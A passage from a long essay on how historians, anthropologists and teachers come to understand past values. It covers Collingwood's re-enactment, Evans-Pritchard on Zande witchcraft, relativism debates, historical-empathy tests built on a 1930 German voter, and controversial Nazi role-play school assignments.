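It follows that x was the thing for Louis to do, but not that he did it, because people often fail to do the sensible thing. Hempel said that to conclude Louis did x, we must add that he was a rational agent and that rational agents in such situations do x, or very probably do. The second addition is the kind of generalisation Dray wanted to avoid.

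Hempel is right about the gap. Donald Davidson put the point more sharply in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), observing that a person can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Louis might have acted because he was tired of the Dutch and thought of the calculation afterwards. A historian therefore needs evidence that this reason moved him, such as plans he drew up beforehand that assumed an English civil war. It is less clear that she needs a law about rational agents in general, since she can learn how Louis made decisions by studying him.

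When Dray's historian "justifies" what Louis did, she is saying what there was reason to do given his aims and beliefs, not defending him. A person who thinks his wars were criminal can say the same. In Raz's terms, this is a detached statement, but it also claims that Louis acted on those reasons.

### Feelings, devils and second sight

Collingwood restricted re-enactment to thought, because someone else can later think through the same argument, while feelings pass with the moment. He wrote that nobody will ever know how the flowers smelt in Epicurus's garden or relive the triumph of Archimedes.

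This is a serious restriction for anyone studying values. A duellist's code worked largely through shame, and an account that leaves out the shame may make his reasons seem weaker than they were. Lawton's doctoral thesis, *All History is the History of Emotion* (2023), reworks the theory in response to recent histories of emotion. Other defenders argue from Collingwood's other books that what he meant by "thought" already includes feelings and desires. A historian can at least follow reasoning in which shame is a premise, such as "if I refuse, I could never face the regiment again", without feeling ashamed herself. If she doesn't relive the feeling along with the reasoning, she may also find it easier to set the code aside afterwards.

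People who act irrationally pose a different problem. Collingwood says that if a ruler did the first thing that came into his head, there is no policy to reconstruct. If a ruler had a policy that we can't discover, as Collingwood was inclined to say of some early Roman emperors, the attempt to write that part of history has failed. The Stanford entry answers the charge of over-rationalising by saying that Collingwood was defining one kind of inquiry, and that working historians may mention irrational motives as freely as they mention earthquakes. This defends his definition but doesn't help a historian who can't make sense of an emperor's decree and wants to know whether the emperor was irrational or she has missed his reasons. Collingwood tended to suspect the historian, writing that those who call a period a dark age only show that they can't rethink its thoughts.

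Collingwood was more optimistic about false beliefs. Suppose a man won't cross the mountains because he fears the devils in them. Collingwood calls it folly for a historian to lecture him that there are no devils, because the belief shaped the man's situation as much as the snow did. The man's reasoning is easy to follow, given that belief.

Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, developed this point by separating whether a belief was true from whether it was rational for someone to hold it. He criticised Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie, who had treated belief in witches among the peasants of sixteenth-century Languedoc as a kind of collective delirium and looked for its causes. Skinner objected that this assumes the peasants reasoned badly without first checking whether they did. If they took the Bible to be the word of God, and the Bible says witches must die, then believing in witches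 may have been reasonable for them. Skinner didn't think every past belief would pass this test. Some people reason badly by the standards of their own time, and a historian should say so. His distinction also applies to some moral beliefs, such as a planter's conclusion that slavery is lawful because scripture permits it. It fits less well when the belief is a basic conviction that the person never inferred from anything.

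Second sight is harder for a historian to rethink than a belief in devils. Collingwood discusses Njal, a lawyer in an Icelandic saga who uses second sight to advise his friends. Even if whole societies once had this power, he says, we could only collect reports of it, not write its history, because the habits of thought behind a way of perceiving are unconscious and nobody can revive them at will. Some values work like the belief in devils, as premises a stranger can borrow, but others may be closer to second sight. For example, an officer in 1820 had learned to hear certain remarks as insults and didn't always need to infer that they were. Collingwood does allow that a historian may train herself to enter into thoughts she once couldn't, which fits Williams's view that a sympathetic outsider can learn to apply "honourable" correctly.

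### People who commit atrocities

Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, wrote that perhaps one must not understand what the Nazis did, because to understand is almost to justify. He meant understanding in the strong sense of putting oneself in another person's place and identifying with him, which is close to what Collingwood asked of historians.

Christopher Browning took the opposite view in *Ordinary Men* (1992), his study of a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews at the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. The commander had offered to release older men who didn't feel up to the shooting, and only about a dozen accepted at first. Browning insisted that explaining is not excusing. He also wrote that he had to accept he might have been either a killer or one of those who refused.

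One policeman told investigators many years after the killings that he had shot only children. He said that the man next to him was shooting their mothers, and that he had reasoned that a child could not live without its mother. A reader can follow this inference and see what is wrong with it. The policeman treated the mothers' deaths as a fixed fact he had to adjust to, when his own unit was killing them. Understanding his reasoning makes the reader's judgement more severe.

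His testimony also supports Hempel's objection, since the argument may have soothed the man's conscience without having anything to do with why he fired. Browning emphasized conformity and deference to authority, while Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, thought the men killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews. Re-enactment can't settle this dispute, because a historian can make sense of the killing on either account. Levi's worry still applies to a historian who stops once she has found reasons that make sense and treats the perpetrator's own story as the explanation.

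### Whose outlook does the rethinking?

Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher, thought that nobody can leave their own outlook behind as Collingwood seems to require. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argued that every reader brings prejudices, by which he meant judgements held before reading, and that a text would mean nothing without them. He described understanding as a "fusion of horizons", in which the reader's outlook and the text's meet and both affect the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that anyone who understands the past will understand it differently from earlier readers. Gadamer admired the logic of question and answer, but he thought that a text can answer questions its author never had in mind.

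Collingwood and Gadamer disagree less than their slogans suggest. Collingwood also says that the historian rethinks a thought in the context of her own knowledge, and that she needs experience similar enough to the author's to do so. He claims only that the argument itself can stay the same in that new context, so that a modern reader can rethink Plato's own reasoning. That seems right for a proof in geometry but more doubtful for Constantine's edict, where a modern reader may read in an idea like "labour shortage" without noticing that no Roman had it. If Gadamer is right, historians have less reason to fear adopting the views of the people they study and more reason to fear presentism, judging the past by modern assumptions without realising it.

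Karsten Stueber defends a version of re-enactment that accepts some of this. In *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006) he distinguishes basic empathy, which lets us see at a glance that someone is angry, from re-enactive empathy, in which we use our own capacity to deliberate to work out why someone's thoughts gave him a reason to act. He argues mainly that no theory could replace re-enactive empathy. A person has thousands of beliefs, and which of them matter depends on the situation in ways that no list of rules captures. We find out what mattered to the officer by imagining that we hold his beliefs and seeing what strikes us as relevant. Stueber accepts that where the other person's culture is remote we need historical knowledge to correct the result. A critic can reply that most of our understanding then comes from the historical knowledge. But someone who knows many facts about 1820 still can't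 tell from them alone which would have weighed most with a frightened lieutenant on a particular morning, and Stueber's argument is strong on that point.

### Could a language model re-enact a thought?

Collingwood's account suggests a way to test whether a language model speaking as Constantine is rethinking the emperor's reasons or only repeating period phrases. One could change a fact and see whether the policy, or the argument for it, changes too. Suppose the treasury taxed land by area alone, so that a missing farmer cost it nothing directly. A model that was rethinking the reasons should argue less strongly for the chains, or find a different argument for them. If it kept demanding them on the old grounds, the speech would be what Collingwood called "dry bones", a past thinker's statements without the thought behind them.

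If a model passed many tests like this, the case for calling what it does re-enactment would rest on Collingwood's own view of the mind. He agreed with Hume that a mind is nothing more than its activities, and if the activity is the same, it is hard to see why the material should matter. Collingwood would surely still have rejected this conclusion. He wrote that he and Euclid were not a pair of typewriters and that a mind is not a machine. His better objection is that a historian must know that she is rethinking someone else's thought. A chatbot can say, when asked, that it is playing Constantine, but nobody has shown whether this is self-knowledge or only another likely continuation of the text.

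Encapsulation is easier to test because it concerns which questions a thought is used to answer. A historian's knowledge of her own time is supposed to keep Nelson's answer from becoming hers. Nothing similar stopped the model fine-tuned on archaic bird names from giving a nineteenth-century answer to a question about the present.

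## What does an anthropologist who suspends judgement commit to?

Collingwood's historian judges a past thought while she rethinks it. Many anthropologists follow a seemingly opposite rule and suspend their own judgement of a people's values while studying them. Critics have long suspected that anyone who does this for years will come to think that no society's values are better than another's.

The suspicion comes largely from the word "relativism", which people use for three things. Descriptive relativism is the claim that cultures differ in their values. Methodological relativism is the rule of suspending judgement to understand. Moral relativism is the claim that no value is valid beyond the culture that holds it. Barnard explains in *From relativism to cognitive science* that Melford Spiro, an anthropologist and critic of relativism, divided it into descriptive, normative and epistemological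 kinds. Spiro's list omits the methodological rule, so it is easy to forget that a person can follow that rule without holding any doctrine about what is right.

### Why the rule does not lead to the doctrine

Suspending judgement while studying a past value system doesn't commit an anthropologist to moral relativism. Similarly, a judge who tells jurors to form no opinion until they have heard the evidence isn't telling them that nobody is guilty. Suppose that slavery is wrong everywhere, even in societies where nobody questions it. A scholar who stops at every line of a planter's letters to condemn him may still misread them, for instance by taking sincere piety for hypocrisy. Suspending judgement would then be good advice even though moral relativism was false.

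The doctrine doesn't entail the rule either. A Victorian who thought that values are valid only within the culture that holds them could still study foreigners with contempt if his own culture's values called for it.

Moral relativism doesn't follow from the fact that cultures differ. People have disagreed about what causes malaria, and we don't conclude that each view was true in the culture that held it. A relativist can reply that medicine has agreed ways of settling disputes and morality has none. That is a serious argument, but fieldwork on what people value can't establish its premise about morality. The doctrine is also difficult to state. Tilley examined 24 formulations in *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism* and found none that was clear, plausible and faithful to what leading relativists wanted to say.

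### From Boas to the human rights declarations

Franz Boas, who did more than anyone to establish anthropology in American universities, wrote in 1887 that civilisation "is relative" and that our ideas are true only so far as our civilisation goes. *Cultural relativism* (2018) treats this as the first statement of the idea. Boas was arguing about how museums should arrange their collections. He wanted curators to group objects by the people who made them, because a rattle might be a toy in one place and a ritual object in another, and displaying all the rattles together would hide the difference. He didn't think that he had to withhold judgement on other societies. In 1938 he moved a resolution against "Aryan" race theory at the American Anthropological Association, which passed it unanimously. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Anthropologists Hit Aryan Theory Decry Discrimination*,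 he called Germany the most "crude" offender.

His student Melville Herskovits went further, defining cultural relativism, in a passage Bagish quotes, as a philosophy of recognizing the dignity in every society's customs and tolerating conventions unlike one's own. On Bagish's reconstruction, Herskovits reasoned that since nobody can show one set of values to be more valid than another, we ought to tolerate them all. But tolerance is also a value, so if no value is valid beyond its culture, people whose culture despises tolerance have no reason to practise it.

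Herskovits wrote the *Statement on Human Rights* that the association's journal published in 1947, while the United Nations was preparing its Universal Declaration. He asked how such a declaration could apply to all human beings without simply stating the values of Western Europe and America. He argued that cultures deserve respect because nobody has discovered a scientific way to rank them. This argument is weak, because the lack of a ranking is no more a reason for respect than for indifference. He allowed that where a government oppresses its citizens or conquers its neighbours, one might appeal to its people's underlying values. Another anthropologist, Julian Steward, complained that this looked like a loophole for condemning Germany. He thought anthropologists had to either tolerate everything or fight intolerance openly.

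Englund (2016), in *Human rights*, thinks critics have been too quick to call the statement relativist. Herskovits pointed out that slave owners had written the noble American documents that preceded the Universal Declaration, and that colonised peoples had heard professions of freedom from the powers that denied it to them. He also accused colonial rulers of exaggerating cultural differences and overlooking a "hard core of similarities". This part of his case is much stronger than the part about ranking, and it doesn't depend on moral relativism, because someone who believes in universal rights can still doubt whether colonial powers should draft the list.

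Fifty-two years later, members of the American Anthropological Association voted for a very different text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999). It takes the Universal Declaration as its "base line" and accepts an ethical responsibility "to protest and oppose" when a society denies people the chance to realise their capacity for culture. It protects people's right to live by their own culture only as long as they don't diminish the same capacity in others. The association had changed its moral position, but it still insisted on respect for concrete human differences and had not told anthropologists to start judging their informants during fieldwork. The *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* adds that Herskovits had written in a personal capacity, although people later took his text for something like official policy.

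By 1999, anthropologists had practical reasons to separate suspending judgement as a research rule from relativism as a moral doctrine. In *Women, Individual Rights and Cultural Relativity*, Nagengast describes how despotic states and patriarchs used the language of cultural relativity to excuse abuses against women. An anthropologist who explains why a community accepts such a practice does not thereby excuse its government.

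### Witchcraft among the Azande

E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s, combined suspension of judgement with open disagreement. His chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, from a 1937 book, begins by saying that witches, as the Azande conceive them, "clearly cannot exist". The rest explains why it is reasonable for a Zande to think they do.

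A Zande boy knocked his foot against a stump in a path, the cut festered, and he blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed about the stump, but said he had been watching for stumps, as every Zande does, and would have seen this one if he had not been bewitched. He added that cuts usually close quickly, and this one had stayed open.

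Evans-Pritchard's best-known example is an old granary that collapses on the people sitting in its shade. The Azande know that termites ate the supports and that the people sat there to escape the heat. A European has the same two explanations and calls the timing coincidence. The Azande also ask why the granary fell on these people at this moment, and answer that a witch was responsible. They call witchcraft the "second spear", after the hunter who puts the second spear into an animal and shares the credit for killing it. If an elephant kills a man, the elephant is the first spear and witchcraft is the second.

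Azande blame witchcraft for misfortune, but they do not accept it as an excuse for lying, theft or adultery. Evans-Pritchard once heard a man plead that witchcraft had made him lie, and everybody present laughed. A writer who knew only that Azande blame witchcraft for misfortune might give a Zande thief the same excuse and think the portrait authentic.

Parts of the chapter present the Zande outlook without marking that Evans-Pritchard doesn't share it. He writes of a man whose groundnuts have failed, "It is an impertinence, an insult, a dirty, offensive trick!" Nobody takes him to be angry with a witch, because the chapter's first sentence has made his own view clear. Strange History's *Evans-Pritchard and the Witch* (2017) reprints another passage, in which he writes, "I have only once seen witchcraft on its path", and describes a light moving behind his servants' huts at midnight. He later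 learned that someone had died in the homestead the light was heading for, which fitted Zande ideas well, though he suspected that somebody had been carrying burning grass.

Evans-Pritchard took part in Zande life so fully that it can be hard to tell depicting a belief from adopting it. The Azande consult an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and asking a question, and they take the answer from whether the bird dies or survives. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison, ran his household by the oracle's answers, and found this as satisfactory as any other method he knew. His daily conduct was close to a believer's. The best evidence that he hadn't adopted the belief is what he told his readers after he stopped living by the oracle.

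Evans-Pritchard stated his verdict in his first sentence, but he never used it to explain why the boy believed in witchcraft. He explained the belief by what the boy knew, what he had noticed and what question he was asking. Suspending judgement in this sense means not using a belief's falsity, or a value's wickedness, to explain why people hold it.

The verdict that there are no witches is a factual claim. If it is true, no witch caused a given death, and vengeance for that death falls on an innocent person. It doesn't follow that vengeance is wrong when somebody really has killed a relative. Evans-Pritchard says that witchcraft beliefs include a system of values, and rejecting those values would take a moral argument as well as a scientific one.

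### Winch's objection and the replies

The philosopher Peter Winch rejected Evans-Pritchard's first sentence, or at least the grounds he gave for such verdicts. According to Mounce (1973), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, both men accepted that a European who explains rain by natural causes has usually not investigated the matter. He explains it as the people he grew up among do, and so does a Zande, whose people explain it differently. Evans-Pritchard added that the scientific explanation agrees with reality and the Zande one doesn't. Winch replied in a 1964 essay that "agreeing with reality" has meaning only within a practice that has its own ways of checking, and that science is only one such practice.

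The Azande hold that a son inherits witchcraft from his father and that it can be found in the belly of a corpse. A few autopsies should therefore show which clans are witches. The Azande see the force of this but don't draw the conclusion, which looks like a contradiction. Winch thought that a European who presses them to draw it is the one making a mistake, because he treats their beliefs as a scientific theory, and they don't use them that way. He compared their rites to prayer, which can express a person's dependence on events beyond his control and isn't a failed attempt to control them.

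Alasdair MacIntyre gave the most effective reply, in 1967. If a modern sceptic's "There are no witches" doesn't deny what a Zande asserts, then "There are witches" can't be a correct translation of what the Zande said. Anyone who can translate the belief can therefore disagree with it. Evans-Pritchard's informants seem to have thought that they were arguing with him about the same world. A woodcarver named Kisanga, whose bowls sometimes split despite his skill, would show him a split bowl as evidence and ask how else to explain it. Mounce came to think that philosophers had used Wittgenstein's idea of separate "language games" to shield practices from criticism in ways Wittgenstein might have rejected.

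Winch's argument is a good warning to anyone who finds a contradiction in a foreign outlook before learning how people use the ideas that seem to conflict. It doesn't show that outsiders must not reach a verdict.

MacIntyre's reply also applies to values. If "slavery is unjust" doesn't deny what Aristotle meant when he called slavery just, we have mistranslated him. A reader who thinks she disagrees with Aristotle must share enough of his notion of justice to have something to disagree about.

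### Geertz against the anti-relativists

By the 1980s, many anthropologists thought their profession had become too relativist. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1984), in *Anti Anti-Relativism*, attacked this view without defending relativism. He compared himself to people who oppose new legal limits on abortion without thinking abortion is a wonderful thing. In his view, relativists worried that people would overvalue what their own society had taught them, while their opponents worried that people would stop valuing anything. Geertz thought the first danger was much more real, since almost everyone he met was already too committed to something.

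Spiro, his main target, had begun as a relativist, but fieldwork changed his mind. On the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, he found hostile feelings among people who showed very little aggression. In Israel, he found that children raised to share on a kibbutz resented sharing, and in Burma, he found that Buddhists who believed in non-attachment were as interested in material things as anyone else. He concluded that many human motives are the same everywhere. He also accused colleagues of using "primitive" societies to criticise their own, for example by arguing that paranoia isn't necessarily an illness because some societies institutionalise it.

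Spiro's objection to that argument is fair, because a practice can exist somewhere, and make sense there, without being healthy or good. But his own findings don't show which values are right, since a motive such as aggression could be universal and still be bad. Geertz saw a danger in treating human nature as a standard of health, because it lets a writer condemn whatever he dislikes as unnatural.

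Geertz insisted that he had strong views about what is commendable, but he rejected the assumption that such views need a foundation outside every culture. In his lecture, he says little about what justifies them instead, so a critic can still ask why an Aztec priest should care what Geertz thinks of human sacrifice. Geertz could follow the research rule without answering that question, which belongs to moral philosophy.

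### When the people studied refuse to let the observer stand aside

Jeanne Favret-Saada, a French anthropologist who studied witchcraft from 1969 in the Bocage, a farming region of western France, found that people there would not let her stay neutral. Evans-Pritchard could argue with the Azande and remain a curious foreigner. But according to the London Review of Books' review of her *Deadly Words*, people in the Bocage assumed that anyone who asked about witchcraft was bewitched, a witch, or an "unwitcher" who lifts spells. On her account, they talk about witchcraft to name a suspect so that an unwitcher knows whom to strike, not to exchange information, so anyone who asks about it is already taking part in the conflict.

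Favret-Saada accepted the roles that the people she studied gave her, and went through dewitching sessions herself. In an essay translated as "Being Affected" (2012), she says that she did not understand the mechanisms of dewitching at all while in the field. She and a colleague worked them out about ten years later from typed records of the sessions. She could study dewitching only by giving up her distance from it, which she regained afterwards.

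This shows that an observer can't always stay neutral when she speaks, whatever she privately thinks. But she can understand a belief without sharing it, as Evans-Pritchard did when he followed the boy's reasoning about the stump without believing in witches. Taking part may still change a person slowly, a process Tanya Luhrmann observed among English magicians and called interpretive drift.

Favret-Saada also corrected ethnographers' habit of crediting their informants with full conviction and then wondering how those informants cope with contrary evidence. Except at rare moments, she wrote, nobody in the Bocage believes in spells with certainty. It is therefore misleading to say "Villagers in the Bocage believe in witchcraft" or to depict a farmer who never doubts it.

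### What changes when the informants are dead

The rule of suspending judgement is fairly easy to apply to people in the past. A historian can explain a planter's defence of slavery by what he read, feared and stood to lose, and leave out her own verdict. Herskovits's political worry mostly doesn't apply, because nobody can impose a declaration of rights on the planters of the 1850s. The people they enslaved belonged to the same society, and many rejected its defence of slavery at the time.

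The anthropologist's chance of being corrected doesn't carry over to past value systems. Evans-Pritchard wrote that one gets a Zande's full ideas about causes only by letting him "fill in the gaps himself". When a Zande said that witchcraft had killed a man, Evans-Pritchard could ask how and why, and learn that the man had hanged himself because he was angry with his brothers. If Evans-Pritchard objected that anger was explanation enough, the Zande would answer that if everyone angry with his brothers killed himself, there would soon be nobody left. An outsider could hardly have guessed that step. A dead planter can't correct anyone, so a historian who finds a similar gap in his letters has to fill it from other evidence, and a language model speaking as him will fill it with whatever seems likely.

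Surviving records are also one-sided in a way that fieldwork needn't be. When a Zande pot cracked in the firing, the potter blamed witchcraft, but his neighbours might blame his workmanship. When a very old man died, his family blamed witchcraft, while unrelated people said he had died of old age, though never in front of the family. Someone who had only the potter's diary and the family's letters would think Azande blamed witches for nearly everything. For the 1850s, accounts by Frederick Douglass and others who had escaped slavery help correct their masters' accounts of themselves. A historian can also test her portrait of a planter by predicting what he argues in letters she has left unread, and then reading them.

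## What do history teachers ask of students who take a past perspective?

Schools in many countries expect students to work out from evidence how people in the past saw their situation, which teachers call historical empathy or historical perspective taking. Students usually have only a few short sources and half an hour, with no further evidence to test their accounts against. Suppose a teacher asks why Germans voted for Hitler in 1930, and a student answers that nobody should vote for a mass murderer. Her moral judgement is sound, but it doesn't explain why people voted for him, and it assumes they knew what would happen in the 1940s.

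### Thinking, feeling and caring

"Empathy" is an unfortunate name for this, because the word ordinarily means sharing somebody's feelings. The British researchers Rosalyn Ashby and Peter Lee used it to mean knowing that people in the past had particular perspectives on their world and being able to see how those perspectives would have affected what they did. Hartmann and Hasselhorn (2008) follow this definition in *Historical Perspective Taking*, and it doesn't require students to feel warmth towards anybody.

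In 1987 Ashby and Lee sorted students' explanations into five levels, which trial by ordeal illustrates. A medieval court might make an accused man carry a hot iron and judge him by how the burn healed. At the lowest level, students say people in those days were stupid. At the second, they offer a stereotype, such as that everyone was religious then. Students at the third level imagine themselves in the court with their own beliefs, and can't see why the man didn't object. At the fourth, they notice that the court had to decide a case without witnesses. At the highest level, they connect the ordeal with the belief that God would protect an innocent man, and with how that society settled disputes in general.

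Even quite young people can do some of this. *Toward Historical Perspective Taking* (Huijgen, van Boxtel and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews with 150 people aged 8 to 25, nearly all of whom understood that trial by ordeal relied on God's intervention. But the interviewers had explained the rationale to them, whereas a student working from sources has to find it.

Keith Barton and Linda Levstik, in *Teaching History for the Common Good* (2004), distinguish recognising a perspective from caring. Recognition includes seeing that people in the past differed from us, that their outlook seemed normal to them, that they disagreed among themselves, and that our own view also depends on our time. Caring is the student's own response, including her judgement that something was wrong. A student can recognise a planter's perspective in detail while caring only about the people he enslaved.

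In *An Updated Theoretical and Practical Model for Promoting Historical Empathy*, Endacott and Brooks (2013) ask students to use both thought and feeling. Their model combines historical context, perspective taking and an "affective connection", in which students draw on their own experience to consider how feelings shaped what someone did. A boy who has been humiliated in front of his friends may better understand why an officer dreaded the contempt of his regiment. The model thus includes the feelings that Collingwood left out of re-enactment, but the boy may also assume that shame meant the same to the officer as it does to him. The lesson sequence ends with reflection, when students relate what they have learned to the present.

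Harnes writes in *What can empirical research tell us about how to develop students’ historical empathy?* that these two frameworks have been particularly influential, and that researchers have moved slightly away from talking about stepping into other people's shoes and towards talking about understanding their perspectives. Barton and Levstik's separation seems more useful for distinguishing between ascribing a view to someone and adopting it. A teacher can mark a student's account of the planter's outlook as accurate or inaccurate, whatever the student feels about him.

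### Would Hannes vote for the Nazis?

Hartmann and Hasselhorn wanted a test of perspective taking that large numbers of students could sit. Their test takes at most 15 minutes and begins with a short invented scene in Düsseldorf in 1930. Hannes, who is 20, works for his father, whose small shoe business is close to collapse. He tells a friend that his father thinks the family was better off under the empire, that the winners of the war are hurting Germany, and that the country needs someone who really takes the lead. He has supported a conservative nationalist party but doubts that it has the right people.

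Students read nine statements relevant to whether Hannes could vote for an antidemocratic party like the Nazi party. They rate how well each statement fits his situation, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very well).

Three of the statements are present-oriented. In one, Hannes certainly won't vote for the Nazis because nobody can approve of what they have done to Germany and the world, although in 1930 they hadn't done it yet. According to another, the Nazis' slogans are easy to see through and will evidently lead to war. In the third, Hannes realises that people can take part in decisions only in a democracy.

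Three contextual statements support the opposite conclusion: Hannes lacks experience of democracy and probably doesn't know the risk, Hitler probably looks to him like a strong leader, and in his situation he sees only democracy's disadvantages. The remaining three statements concern his role, for example as a businessman's son who will probably vote conservative but not necessarily Nazi.

A student who reasons from the situation of 1930 should reject the present-oriented statements and accept the contextual ones. Hartmann and Hasselhorn gave the task to students from ten classes at three German grammar schools and analysed 170 answers. Students who accepted one kind of statement tended to reject the other, so the two kinds formed opposite ends of one scale. The statements about his role fitted less well, and the researchers had to drop one of them.

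They then grouped the students statistically by their pattern of answers. About a quarter strongly rejected the present-oriented statements and strongly accepted the contextual ones. Two thirds leaned the same way more mildly, and a tenth, the presentist group, leaned towards the present-oriented statements. The first group had better history grades than the other two. The middle group's grades were no better than the presentist group's, although their answers were nearly opposite, which is a reason to be cautious in interpreting a moderate score. All the students came from the top track of the German school system, so presentism may be more common elsewhere.

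To score high, a student has to judge how Hannes would probably vote. She doesn't have to approve of his vote, and a committed anti-fascist who knows the period should do better than a Nazi sympathiser who doesn't. She reads about Hannes in the third person and answers as herself rather than speaking as him.

The task mainly shows whether students can set aside facts that Hannes couldn't have known. It tests their understanding of his values less than it seems to. Two of the present-oriented statements fail because they assume he knew what the Nazis would do later, and the contextual ones explain his vote by ignorance, hardship and a wish for strong leadership. Neither the scene nor any of the nine statements mentions Jews, so a student could get full marks while picturing every Nazi voter as a decent young man who had been misled. The task doesn't show whether students could attribute antisemitism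 to Hannes, which would be a harder test and the one that matters to anyone worried about sanitisation.

Treating the Nazi vote as the expected answer is also a problem. Fewer than one in five voters chose the party in September 1930, so a student who expects Hannes to stay with the conservatives may understand the period well. This could partly explain why the statements about his role produced odd results.

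Huijgen and colleagues tested the task in the Netherlands, first with 1,270 pupils aged 10 to 17. Older pupils did better, though even those in upper elementary school could do some of it. From about age 11, pupils favoured the contextual statements over the present-oriented ones. Later, they gave the task to 143 students aged 15 and 16 and studied the reasoning of 36 by having them think aloud. Most did well, and the successful ones used several different strategies.

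The Dutch team also wrote a version about American slavery, built around the testimony of a formerly enslaved man whose master had shot his mother, but it worked badly. The slavery version scored 0.25 and the Hannes version 0.62 on a standard measure of whether a test's statements measure the same thing, where 1 is perfect. Students' total scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.23. The topic may not explain these results, because the students knew less about slavery and the new version also asked them to judge how useful statements were for describing relations between slaves and owners. Still, a student who can take Hannes's perspective may not be able to take a planter's. Hartmann, Sauer and Hasselhorn (2009), in *Perspektivenübernahme als Kompetenz für den Geschichtsunterricht*, also discuss how far such measures depend on their historical context.

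### Does teaching it work, and does it make students lenient?

Teaching can improve contextual reasoning. Huijgen tested a set of teaching principles in a unit on the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, with 131 students aged 15 and 16. Students who took the unit improved significantly more than a control group. The study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *A systematic review of pedagogical interventions on the learning of historical literacy in schools* reaches a similar conclusion about historical skills in general. It finds that lessons are more likely to help when they target one specific skill and give students a structured method for it, but the studies differ too much to show which method is best.

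Parents and teachers may worry more about what happens to students' moral judgement. Huijgen and Holthuis insist that promoting contextualisation does not mean encouraging students to condone past wrongs, and that students who find slavery or child labour awful are not mistaken. Experiments are needed to test whether students who practise explaining such wrongs become more lenient anyway, and researchers have hardly measured this.

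The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by De Leur, van Boxtel and Wilschut (2017), in *‘I Saw Angry People and Broken Statues’*. They gave 254 Dutch students, aged 14 to 16, the same sources on the Iconoclasm of 1566, when Protestants raided Catholic churches and smashed the statues. Within each class, they randomly assigned students to one of three writing tasks. Some had to imagine that they lived in 1566 and had gone to watch against their parents' orders, then describe what they saw and thought. Others described what a fictional 14-year-old called Jacob saw and thought. The rest described what happened.

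Writing as "I" led students to pass moral judgement more often than students in the other groups, mostly against the Iconoclasm. Presentism was also most common in their accounts, appearing in 24 of 83, compared with 14 of 69 accounts about Jacob and 9 of 79 plain descriptions. One student, for example, wrote that people should respect one another. Nearly a third of the students who just described the event explained both the Catholic and Protestant points of view, while very few in the other two groups did.

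This is some evidence against the fear that writing in the first person makes students absorb past values. The students read their own values into the past, as Gadamer would have expected. But they were told to imagine themselves in 1566, not to speak as a convinced Calvinist whose outlook they had studied. De Leur and colleagues also measured judgements in the written accounts and didn't test whether the students' views had changed afterwards.

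A proper test of whether such lessons make students more lenient would have them judge the same act before and after, and would measure blame and approval separately. A student might come to blame Hannes less because he could not have foreseen the war, yet think just as badly of the party he voted for and be no closer to adopting his politics.

### Two assignments that caused protests

In April 2013, an English teacher in Albany, New York, assigned three classes of tenth-graders a persuasive writing exercise in which they had to research Nazi propaganda and treat the teacher as a Nazi official who doubted their loyalty. The Los Angeles Times' *English assignment using Nazi propaganda embarrasses Albany, N.Y.* (2013) quotes the central instruction, "You must argue that Jews are evil", and the requirement to provide "solid rationale from government propaganda". About a third of the students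 refused.

The superintendent, Marguerite Vanden Wyngaard, apologised and said the assignment should have been worded differently, though she saw no malice in it. According to Reason's *Do You Know Who Else Asked Students to Write About Why Jews Are Evil?*, the class was due to read *Night*, Elie Wiesel's memoir of the Holocaust. Waldman (2013) reported in the Albany *Times Union* that the district put the teacher on paid leave, that the teacher did not return that school year, and that trainers from the Anti-Defamation League worked with staff and students.

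The Forward quotes instructions that told students to "pretend" the teacher belonged to the Nazi government, so nobody could fairly have taken the essays for the students' own opinions. The assignment's main failure was its choice of voice, because students themselves had to make a convincing case against Jews. They had no particular German, such as Hannes, whose reasons they could reconstruct, so they practised writing propaganda without learning why anyone believed it. Asking for "solid rationale" made this worse, because a historian would want to know why such poor reasons persuaded people. Reading *Night* might have brought the students back to their own judgement, but they had to write the case against Jews first.

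In 2017, a teacher in Oswego County, also in New York, asked high-school students to write as Nazi officials, with some arguing for the Final Solution and others against it. According to the instructions, the aim was not to make students sympathise with the Nazis. Two students, Jordan April and Archer Shurtliff, objected publicly. The state's education commissioner, MaryEllen Elia, at first defended the exercise as a way to develop critical thinking, then said the teacher should not have set it.

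This assignment gave students a more definite historical role and told them plainly that they needn't agree with it. The framing still failed because it presented genocide as a debate with two sides. It was also historically inaccurate, because the senior officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 discussed how to organise the murder of Europe's Jews, which had already begun, not whether it should happen. The choice of voice was poor too, since students on one side had to invent arguments for killing people.

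Either teacher could have asked students to explain, in the third person, why a particular official or voter accepted a piece of propaganda, and then to write in their own voice about what was false and wrong in it.

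## Does voicing a view change the person who voices it?

De Leur and colleagues examined what their students wrote about the Iconoclasm, but not what the students thought afterwards. Since the 1950s, social psychologists have studied whether voicing a view changes a person's own opinion, usually by having people argue for something they reject and then asking what they think. The best evidence suggests that a few minutes of arguing shifts people's opinions slightly, but psychologists still disagree about why.

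### Talking oneself round

Irving Janis and Bert King published the first well-known experiment, "The Influence of Role-Playing on Opinion Change", in 1954. They had students give a short talk from an outline, as though they sincerely held its position, while other students listened. In a second study, published in 1956, they compared people who improvised a speech with people who read out a prepared one and concentrated on delivery. Summarising the results in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) write that the improvisers' private opinions moved towards the position they had argued for, and further than those of the listeners or the readers.

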